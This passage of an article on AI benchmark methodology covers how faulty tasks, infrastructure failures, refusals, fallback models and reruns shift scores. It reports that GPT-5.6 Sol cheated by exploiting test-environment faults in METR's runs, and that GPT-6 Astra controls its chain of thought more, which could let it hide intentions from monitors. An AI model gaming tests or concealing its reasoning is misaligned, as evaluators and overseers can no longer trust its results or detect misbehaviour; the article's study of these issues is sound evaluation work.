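Anthropic has changed its denominator too. According to Epoch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score covered 489 tasks, while scores for later releases covered all 500 because the problems had been fixed. Any measure of the improvement from 3.7 Sonnet to its successors would need to allow for the 11 tasks that only the successors attempted.

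As of late 2026, these exclusions are a smaller problem for SWE-bench Verified than the faulty tasks that counted towards scores. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, more than three times the 23 that OpenAI had excluded as unusable. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features not mentioned in the task description.

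OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advises other developers to do the same. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

A benchmark's maintainers can repair a faulty task instead of leaving it out. This keeps the task in the denominator but may change which models solve it. Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues found three main kinds of fault, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had stopped working properly because outside software or websites had changed, and eight had unsuitable computing resources or settings.

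Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points, or about 11 of the 89 tasks. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The ranking barely changed. No agent moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

The results on single tasks changed much more:

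| Repaired task | Pass rate in version 2.0 | Pass rate in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first five account for almost two thirds of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On many of these tasks, the old tests rejected agents' valid solutions. The last task had the opposite fault, because a broken set-up left the old tests without the correct answer and they accepted solutions that the repaired tests reject.

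Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 repaired tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. The smaller changes could easily be due to chance, since the agents ran again for each version. The average pass rate on the 28 tasks rose from 35% to 48%, which adds about 4.2 points to a score over all 89 tasks.

### FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro

Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard maths problems, in June 2026. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed 7.

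A revision of that size can change a score substantially. Suppose a model had solved 17 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, or 34%, and none of these was among the 19 faulty ones. Removing seven faulty problems would raise its score to 17/43, or 40%. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would get 29/43, or 67%, without any change in the model. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that the actual revision also raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

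OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar faults in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Both looked only at tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed others.

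Removing these tasks could raise or lower scores. The best models had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution, so models must be passing some of the broken ones. Some tasks have tests lenient enough to accept an incomplete solution, which could explain this. Removing those tasks would tend to lower scores, while removing tasks with overly strict tests would raise them.

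Removing tasks has usually raised scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed the tasks flagged by its audit from five benchmarks, and the average score rose on every one, by about 13 points on DABstep, a data analysis benchmark. This may be partly because of how people look for faults. If an auditor starts with tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, they will mostly find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient tend to be on tasks that models pass, where nobody has reported a problem.

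### Why the old model needs a new score

As METR's expanded task suite showed, a developer can't compare a new model's score on a revised benchmark with the old model's published score. On Terminal-Bench, this comparison would have shown a 12.1-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 even though the model was the same. The ranking stayed stable because most agents gained together, so it can't be used to work out how much of a particular gain came from the repairs.

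A developer also can't add the same few points to every old score. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line that predicts an agent's score on version 2.1 from its score on 2.0. Opus 4.6 with Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line, while the two weakest agents scored lower on 2.1 than on 2.0. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

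The developer therefore has to score the old model again, but this doesn't always mean running it again. Under the rules for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the current version, a change to anything that affects the agent's attempt, such as the instructions or the time limit, requires a new run. A change to the tests alone requires only regrading. If the maintainers change only the documentation, for example, the old results still stand.

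Regrading can recover a lot if the evaluator has saved the agents' output. Five of the 28 repairs in version 2.1 changed only the tests, including the one that raised polyglot-c-py from 5% to 80%. An evaluator with the old files could have found most of that improvement without paying for new runs.

Removing tasks for good reasons can also shift the comparison. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two that were removed because of refusals. Dropping the first two lowers the score of any model that solves them, and dropping the other two helps a model that refuses them more than one that doesn't. If the developer has retired the old model and can't run it again, the only option left is to compare the two models on the tasks that the revision didn't change. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, that would be 61 of the 89 tasks.

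## Which failed runs belong to the model and which to the infrastructure?

In the invented comparison, the gain was 4.0, 5.0 or 5.7 points, depending on how the evaluator treated 40 infrastructure failures. All three figures assume that the evaluator labelled those 40 runs correctly. Labelling is easy when a power cut ends a run, but harder when a model starts a program that uses up the memory, because either a program that needed less memory or a machine that had more would have prevented the crash.

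### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Anthropic runs Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a difference in how strictly the two set-ups enforced the same limits.

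Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processors. The software that manages containers has one setting for how much memory to reserve for a container and another for how much the container can use before the software kills it. Terminal-Bench specified one amount per task, and Anthropic used it for both settings, so the software killed any container that exceeded that amount even briefly. The hosting company behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily.

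To measure the effect of resource limits, Anthropic ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict limits to none. The Claude model, the tasks and the scaffold stayed the same.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Specified amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specified amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (*p* = 0.40) |
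| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the specified amount, prevented crashes without clearly raising the score. Anthropic says most runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the model wasn't on the way to a correct solution when it hit the limit. An evaluator who excluded those runs would have treated them as if they were as likely to succeed as the rest.

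Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise, so the rest must come from chance or from runs that wouldn't have crashed anyway. Removing the limit also made the benchmark easier, because the model could install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory, and so could solve tasks that had been out of reach.

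Anthropic saw the same pattern with its other models, though the size of the effect varied. It also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. One would expect a smaller effect, because these problems need less memory.

These differences matter because the best models often have similar scores. On the October 2026 leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. The gap between each model and the next is smaller than the 6 points that Anthropic's model gained on version 2.0 without being changed. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless they know the set-ups matched.

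### When the model picks a memory-hungry method

One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing Python's usual data science packages. This works if the memory limit is generous, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the maths themselves using only what comes with Python and stay within the limit.

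The crash is partly the first model's failure, because a different model can solve the task in the same container. It looks like an infrastructure failure because the log shows that the container was killed for using too much memory. A customer running the first model with the same amount of memory would have had the same crash. Excluding the run would inflate the first model's score and hide the second model's more efficient use of memory.

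There is also a case for not counting this failure against the model. Most human programmers would install the same packages, and on an ordinary laptop this would cause no trouble. The model may not have had accurate information about the limit, because some standard commands report the memory of the whole computer instead of the container's share. If memory use went over the limit for only a second, the same run might have passed on the leaderboard's more lenient servers.

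An evaluator can start by checking whether the task's reference solution runs reliably in the container. When Buchanan and colleagues revised Terminal-Bench, they raised tight limits to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. If the reference solution doesn't fit within the limits, a crash shouldn't count against the model. Even if it fits, the limits may be too low for another valid method.

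Anthropic recommends reserving the specified amount of memory for each container but killing the container only when it exceeds a higher limit. The evaluator should set that limit so that scores at the two amounts differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specified amount removed nearly two thirds of the infrastructure errors. If a model still runs out of memory, the evaluator can fairly count the crash as the model's failure, because the model had a reasonable allowance.

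This remedy has the same weakness as a claim of "no significant drop". A *p*-value of 0.40 doesn't show that tripling the resources had no effect on the score, and a larger experiment might show that the 2-point rise is real. The rise matters less if every model gets the same allowance from the start, but it would distort the comparison if the evaluator gave extra memory only to the runs that crashed.

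### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Justin Bauer, a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, reports that agents failed some tasks in version 3.0 only because they were given too little time or computing power. He also checked whether the hardest tasks were possible and found that a few were not, even though they had passed every review before release.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose lower limits that didn't affect the scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, designed the method and ran the calibration. The maintainers also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models now rarely or never reach.

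Most of the remaining errors are refusals and runs in which the model exceeded its output limit. More memory or time can't fix either. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with the output limit and sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and solved only 12.4% of tasks. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so some of Sonnet 5's failures may be due to the set-up.

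A long time limit also favours some models over others. Sonnet 5.5 ranks higher than GPT-6 Astra, but it used 19.4 billion tokens to GPT-6 Astra's 1.5 billion. With a one-hour limit, the order might be different. Neither limit is wrong, but the eight-hour ranking doesn't show which model would give a company more answers quickly.

### Timeouts

A timeout ends a run that has used up its allotted time. One reason to count the run as a failure is that speed is part of the job, as when an engineer whose website is down needs it repaired today. But speed also depends on things other than the model, such as how busy the developer's servers are, which is a reason to exclude the run. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of this, but didn't measure the effect.

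Timeouts are so common that excluding them changes the score a lot. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts caused more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and about 68% with some scaffolds. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and 20 of its 40 failures are timeouts, excluding the timeouts raises its score from 60% to 75% (60/80).

Some of these timeouts were due to the scaffold. With GPT-5.4, two scaffolds differed by 20 points under the normal time limit, but the gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time. With GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two other models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each scaffold tended to fail in the same way with both models. One tended to idle until time ran out, while another often reached its maximum number of turns. The study covered only two models,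 but it suggests that a developer who changes the model and the scaffold together can't tell which caused a change in timeouts.

An evaluator can also stop the run when time runs out and grade the work the agent has done so far. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes this rule for FrontierCode, one of the coding benchmarks in the company's ranking of models. Under this rule, an agent that has fixed the bug but is still checking its work at the time limit gets credit for the fix. Telling the agent its time limit, as Terminal-Bench did in version 3.0, also helps, because a timeout can then more fairly be counted as the model's failure.

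The grading software can time out too. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis counts this as a failure by the model. That is fair if the model wrote a very slow program, but not if the grading computer was overloaded. An evaluator could find out which happened by grading the same files again on an idle computer.

### API errors

Evaluators usually reach a model through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. When a request fails, Artificial Analysis retries it up to 30 times, then has a person review any question that failed every time. It doesn't publish results affected by persistent errors.

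Retrying a request that returned nothing is usually harmless, because the evaluator has no answer yet that could influence the decision to retry. But retries can make an unreliable service look more reliable than it is. A customer whose software gives up after three attempts would see failures that the evaluator's 30 attempts had hidden. Epoch AI therefore counts such errors when it compares hosting companies but not when it compares models.

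Artificial Analysis has stricter rules for some tests. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, errors and missing attempts score zero, so every model's score is calculated over 500 attempts. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, tasks that end in an error also score zero. Keeping the denominator fixed prevents a model's score from rising because failed runs on hard tasks were excluded, but the score may fall because of a server failure the model didn't cause.

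### Token limits

A token limit caps how much text a model can produce. Whether a run that hits the limit counts as the model's failure depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack benchmark. If the benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capability, a small budget that cuts the agent off makes the score too low. If it is meant to measure one model with one scaffold and one budget, the limit is part of the test, and the score is correct but may not apply to users with a bigger budget.

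The difference can be large. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents that kept improving as their token use grew by orders of magnitude. For such agents, a score at any fixed token budget is one point on a rising curve, and the ranking of models may change with the budget.

It also matters who set the output limit. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, write as much as their developers allow. A model that hits this limit can also hit it when a customer uses it, so counting the run as a failure seems right. If the evaluator set a lower limit to save money, the failure is at least partly due to the set-up.

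### Refusals

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which a model openly declines a task, from soft refusals, in which it stops working on the task without explaining why. Evaluators have scored both as failures. Soft refusals are easy to miss because the results look the same as when a model gets stuck.

Refusing a legitimate task doesn't help the person who asked, which is a good reason to count the refusal as a failure by the model. But the score then measures willingness as well as ability. If a task asks for something dangerous, refusing may be the right answer, and the task probably shouldn't be in a test of ability.

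Excluding refusals has a cost of its own, because a model that refused its hardest tasks would raise its score. In the invented comparison, the old model refused 26 tasks and the new one 16. The evaluator could count these refusals, exclude them, or hand the new model's refusals to the old model:

| Treatment of refusals | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 756/1,000 = 75.6% | 796/1,000 = 79.6% | 4.0 points |
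| Exclude each model's own | 756/974 = 77.6% | 796/984 = 80.9% | 3.3 points |
| Let the old model answer for the new one | 756/1,000 = 75.6% | 802/1,000 = 80.2% | 4.6 points |

Excluding refusals reduces the gain because the old model refused more often and so benefits more from the exclusion. In the last row, the new model's score rises because the old model had solved 6 of the 16 tasks that the new one refused. Those six new regressions disappear from the results, although the new model still refuses the tasks.

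### Safeguard blocks and fallback models

Some commercial models now work like the last row. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for dangerous content, such as biology or hacking. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests. Through the API, a blocked request produced a refusal unless the customer had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

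Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on and counted the fallback answers as part of Fable 5's score. Fable 5 ranked first with 64.9 points, and the fallback was involved in about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the fallback rate was 9% and Fable 5 scored more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. Those 9% of questions should add little to the lead, because Opus 4.8 answered them in both cases. The fallback therefore makes the two models look more alike than they are, at least on questions where Fable 5 would have done better by itself.

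Another tester, Vals AI, published scores both with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and with every refusal counted as a failure. The newsletter article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures hardly changed Fable 5's overall score, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. About 40% of the correct answers in the higher score must therefore have come from Opus 4.8. A chemist looking only at the overall score could not have seen this drop.

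Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 worked on alone from start to finish. It solved 22.8% of these, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. When the safeguards passed a task to Opus 4.8, sometimes halfway through, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate across both groups was 22.0%.

The article says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but the combined rate implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15%. The two percentages may refer to different sets of tasks. With so many tasks in dispute, the 1-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of which model is better.

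A blended score is more useful to a customer, who gets the blended service. A researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 can do needs its score on the tasks it answered without the fallback, and the number of those tasks. Artificial Analysis says in its general policy that questions blocked by every available API may lower a model's score, but that the effect isn't material. Without the fallback, the effect on Fable 5's score on science questions would clearly have been material.

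Blended scores also make updates harder to interpret, because the safeguards can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic later sent blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5, which could have raised Fable 5's blended score without any change to Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Part of any gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 might therefore come from fewer blocked requests rather than better answers.

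To separate these effects, an evaluator has to know which model produced each answer. The API gives the same stop reason, "refusal", whether the model declined or a classifier blocked the request, but a second field names the classifier (Anthropic). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who saved only the answers would have credited all of them to Fable 5.

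### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating runs

METR's (2026) June test of GPT-5.6 Sol is the most extreme example so far of a result that depends on the scoring rule. In some runs, Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking the rules instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

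METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

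The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The choice of rule also affects Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. Under either of the other two rules, Sol's estimate would be far above Opus 4.6's.

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success gives it credit for a task it didn't solve. But counting the run as a failure could underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the run would be neutral only if Sol cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved.

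Discarding the cheating runs also removes the data that METR needs most. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which it reaches 50%. Long tasks help locate that point more than the short tasks that Sol nearly always solves, but the technology news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. After METR discarded the runs, several informative long tasks had no results left.

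The curve then has to extend well beyond the remaining data, where a small change in its slope can move the 50% point by hundreds or thousands of hours, so the confidence interval for that estimate reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on six of them, and on the other four it solves one and fails three without cheating. Its success rate is 10% if the cheating runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 25% if the evaluator discards them. The 25% is based on only four tasks, so one different result would change it by 25 points.

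METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates reliable. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both get the same wording.

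### The bias from selective reruns

Many evaluators rerun runs labelled as infrastructure failures instead of excluding them. This is fair if the label is correct, but if the model caused the failure, it gets a second attempt that it wouldn't have had after a success.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each run. In 1,000 runs, it passes 600 and fails 400. The evaluator mistakes 20% of the failures, or 80 runs, for infrastructure failures and reruns them. The model passes 60% of these reruns, or 48. Its score is now 648/1,000, or 64.8%, which is 4.8 points too high.

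In general, if *p* is the true pass rate and *m* is the share of genuine failures that the evaluator mislabels, then:

- score after one round of reruns = *p* + *m* × (1 − *p*) × *p*

If the evaluator makes the same mistake with the reruns and keeps rerunning until no run has that label, the score rises to 65.2%, the same as if the 80 runs had been excluded (600/920). Rerunning therefore doesn't avoid the bias from wrong exclusions, even though the final table shows 1,000 valid results and no exclusions.

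This calculation applies to a model with a 60% chance of solving each task. The bias is usually smaller because tasks differ in difficulty. If the model always solved 600 of the tasks and never solved the other 400, rerunning failures would not change the score.

A developer could also produce a gain this way by accident. Engineers often examine a new model's failures more closely than an old model's, to check that the new set-up works. If they mislabel 20% of the new model's genuine failures as infrastructure failures, and none of the old model's, two identical models with a 60% pass rate will appear to differ by 4.8 points.

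An evaluator can check the labels by rerunning both the failures blamed on infrastructure and a random sample of the other failures, some of which will pass by luck. If the two groups have about equally hard tasks and the first doesn't pass more often, the labels probably don't identify runs that failed for outside reasons.

### Deciding the rules before the runs

The simplest way to guard against biased exclusions is to write down exactly which events make a run invalid before anyone sees a score. A container failing to start is a good criterion, because it happens before the model has done anything. Whether a run "looked unfair" is a poor one, since people are more likely to think so when the model they favour has failed.

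The rule should apply to passes as well as failures. Suppose a network fault interrupts 50 runs, and the model passes 30 and fails 20. If the evaluator reruns only the 20 failures, the score can rise but not fall. If the evaluator thinks the fault is serious enough to invalidate a run, all 50 should be rerun. Faults that help a model are also easy to overlook, because people rarely complain about a run that passed.

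The rules have to cover cases where one problem leads to another. If a model fills the disk, the database may crash and the connection may drop, and the last line of the log will mention only the connection. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) instructs the labeller to give a single root cause instead of every symptom, and not to invent a cause when there is no identifiable error. A single label works well for the full disk, but it is misleading when a crash is due to both a tight limit and a wasteful method. The evaluator could mark such a run as disputed and calculate the score twice, counting the run once as a model failure and once as an infrastructure failure.

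As with other failure modes, whoever assigns the labels shouldn't know which model produced the run. They also shouldn't know whether the run passed. They can check much of the evidence about infrastructure, such as memory use and server errors, without knowing either. A program can apply the written rules to clear cases.

Both models should get the same number of retries, and the evaluator should use the first valid result instead of the best one. If either model's run fails for a reason that could have affected both, such as an overloaded server, it is safer to rerun both models on that task under the same conditions.

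Finally, the evaluator needs to record the reason for each decision and keep the evidence behind it, including how the run ended, the memory and time it used, and which model answered. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also saving the grader's input, criteria and decision, because grading can go wrong. Someone who disagrees with a rule can then apply a different one to the same runs. METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had labelled the cheating runs and kept them.

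## What should a model comparison report, and what do developers report now?

The main results of a comparison fit on about a page. The sample report below uses the invented comparison and adds a few details about the set-up and the broken runs.

### A sample report

Both models attempted the same 1,000 tasks once each, in the same week, with the same prompts, software, memory and time limits. Before the first run, the evaluator chose the 40 high-severity tasks, the exclusion rules and the main measure. That measure is the gain across all 1,000 tasks, with broken runs counted as failures.

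| | Old model | New model | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tasks | 75.6% | 79.6% | +4.0 points (1.5 to 6.5) |
| 960 routine tasks | 75.0% | 80.0% | +5.0 points (2.5 to 7.5) |
| 40 high-severity tasks | 90.0% | 70.0% | −20.0 points (−34 to −6) |
| Harmful actions | 4 | 15 | +11 (3 to 19) |

| | All tasks | Routine | High-severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed failures | 100 | 99 | 1 |
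| New regressions | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Unchanged failures | 144 | 141 | 3 |
| Solved by both | 696 | 669 | 27 |

With one run per task, some of these fixes and regressions are due to chance. Forty runs broke down, none of them on a high-severity task:

| Reason | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Container failed to start | 6 | 8 |
| Connection lost | 4 | 7 |
| Container ran out of memory | 0 | 15 |
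| Total | 10 | 30 |

The gain is 4.0 points if the broken runs count as failures, 5.0 on the 960 tasks where both models have a valid result, and 5.7 if each model's mean leaves out only its own broken runs. The gain is between 3.0 and 7.0 points whatever the missing results would have been. A separate file lists both results for every task, with the reason for any exclusion.

Readers should question the last row of reasons. Only the new model ran out of memory, so it may have caused those 15 crashes. If those crashes count as failures and the evaluator excludes only the other 25 broken runs, the gain is 4.4 points instead of 5.7.

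### Who should switch?

A company that uses the model to write product descriptions has no high-severity tasks. It would see 50 fewer failures per 1,000 tasks and should probably switch. It should still test the new model on its own prompts first, because the new model fails 51 of the 720 routine tasks (7.1%) that the old one solved.

For a bank or a hospital, the decision depends on how often severe tasks come up and how bad a failure would be:

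| Severe share of the work | Routine failures per 1,000 tasks | Severe failures per 1,000 tasks | Switching pays if a severe failure is less bad than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 fewer | 2 more | 25 routine failures |
| 4% | 48 fewer | 8 more | 6 routine failures |
| 10% | 45 fewer | 20 more | 2.25 routine failures |
| 20% | 40 fewer | 40 more | 1 routine failure |

Few hospitals would accept 20 more severe failures in return for 45 fewer routine ones. The 20-point drop is uncertain because it comes from only 40 tasks. But even if the true drop is 6 points, the smallest drop in the interval, a hospital where 10% of tasks are severe should switch only if a severe failure is less than 7.5 times as bad as a routine one.

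A customer who can recognize severe tasks in advance could also use both models, giving the 40 severe tasks to the old one and the rest to the new one. Together they would solve 804 tasks, more than either does alone. This wouldn't prevent every harmful action, though. The new model took 15 harmful actions but failed only 12 severe tasks, so at least three of those actions were on tasks that looked routine.

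### Release rules

A developer has to make one decision for all customers, usually by a rule. The developer can measure a rule's false alarms by submitting the old model again under a new name. Because the model hasn't changed, any rejection is a false alarm. Suppose the old model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 routine tasks, always gets the same result on the other 860, and solves each severe task 95% of the time.

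| Rule | New model | Chance of rejecting an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| The mean must not fall | Accepted | 47% |
| Regressions on at most 5% of the tasks the old model solved | Rejected (7.9%) | 1% |
| On each slice, the interval must exclude a loss of more than 2 points | Rejected (severe slice) | About 90% |
| No regressions on severe tasks | Rejected (9) | 86% |

The threshold on the mean rejects an unchanged model almost half the time, because a repeat evaluation will score slightly lower that often by chance. Allowing a drop of one point would reduce the rate of wrong rejections to about 8%. But the threshold's main fault is that it accepts the invented new model, whose severe failures have tripled.

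A cap on regressions raises few false alarms if it is well above the number expected by chance, which is about 27 here. A 3% cap would reject the unchanged model more than 80% of the time. The cap also does not account for severity, so a new model could fail all 36 severe tasks that the old one solved and still meet the 5% cap if it had no other regressions. The invented model would exceed the 5% cap even without its nine severe regressions, because its other 51 regressions come to 6.7%.

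The last two rules reject the invented model for a better reason, but with 40 severe tasks and one run each, they would also reject most harmless updates. If both models ran each severe task ten times (800 runs in total) and the margin were 5 points, the check on severe tasks would reject an unchanged model only about 10% of the time. That result would apply only to these 40 tasks and couldn't be generalized to other severe tasks.

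For the veto, the developer could rerun each task with an apparent severe regression ten times and count the regression only if the new model fails at least five times. This test would almost never reject an unchanged model, but it would miss a real drop in a task's success rate from 95% to 70% about 85% of the time. For this benchmark, the best rule is probably a small allowance on the mean plus a margin on the severe slice, with repeated runs on that slice.

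### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports changes by category for most kinds of test, but gives error bars for only some of them. The table of jailbreak results includes a 95% interval for every score. On prompts about hacking, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help 59.0% of the time (53.9 to 64.1), and Astra refused 91.5% of the time (88.4 to 94.4). The table of harms in office work, such as unauthorized transactions, has no intervals.

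OpenAI reports several regressions. The most important one concerns Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI monitors this text for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra's is less revealing than Sol's. Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than Sol does. When OpenAI asked the models to follow an odd instruction in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra managed it in 60.9% of medium-length samples and Sol in 16.1%. A model that can do this might also be able to hide its intentions. OpenAI lists this regression among the most important safety facts about the launch, alongside the improvements.

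The card also covers GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September. It scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench, a test of health advice, and OpenAI gives enough detail to show how much the loss depends on the scoring. HealthBench tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, and GPT-6 Sol writes much shorter answers than its predecessor:

| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | Unadjusted change | Length-adjusted change |
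|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −8.5 points | −3.8 points |
| HealthBench Hard | −9.0 | −3.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | −4.6 | +0.3 |
| HealthBench Consensus | +0.5 | +0.7 |

On the Professional version, which is meant for clinicians, the same answers count as either a small gain or a clear loss, depending on whether the score is adjusted for length. A customer who likes short answers should probably use the adjusted score, but one who needs every relevant warning in the answer might prefer the unadjusted score.

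OpenAI reports statistical significance less consistently. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models, scored higher than its predecessor in five of six tests of safety for teenagers. OpenAI says the drop in the sixth, on self-harm, is not statistically significant but doesn't say whether the five gains are, so readers need a confidence interval for each of the six changes.

The card doesn't include task-by-task results. On OpenAI's matched coding tasks, for example, serious misconduct flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. If each flag was on a separate task, Astra could have avoided 39 of Sol's failures and added none, or avoided all 73 and added 34 new ones. OpenAI must have the data to tell which, since it ran both models on the same tasks.

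OpenAI states some of its exclusion rules but gives few counts. One of its biology tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and a score of 80% is one sign that a model needs stronger safeguards. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which implies 16 such answers. The biosecurity group SecureBio excludes refusals when it scores its own tests. Excluding all 16 answers from OpenAI's test would give 38/44, or 86.4%. Counting them as correct is sensible when testing for danger, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer, but 63.3% is the relevant score for a customer who wants help in the laboratory.

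When OpenAI revised five of its alignment tests in September, it reran Astra and the older models. One of the tests measures whether a model tries to get around a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 5% on the first version and 7.3% on the revised one, so its old score would have been the wrong baseline for results on the revised test.

### Anthropic and Epoch AI

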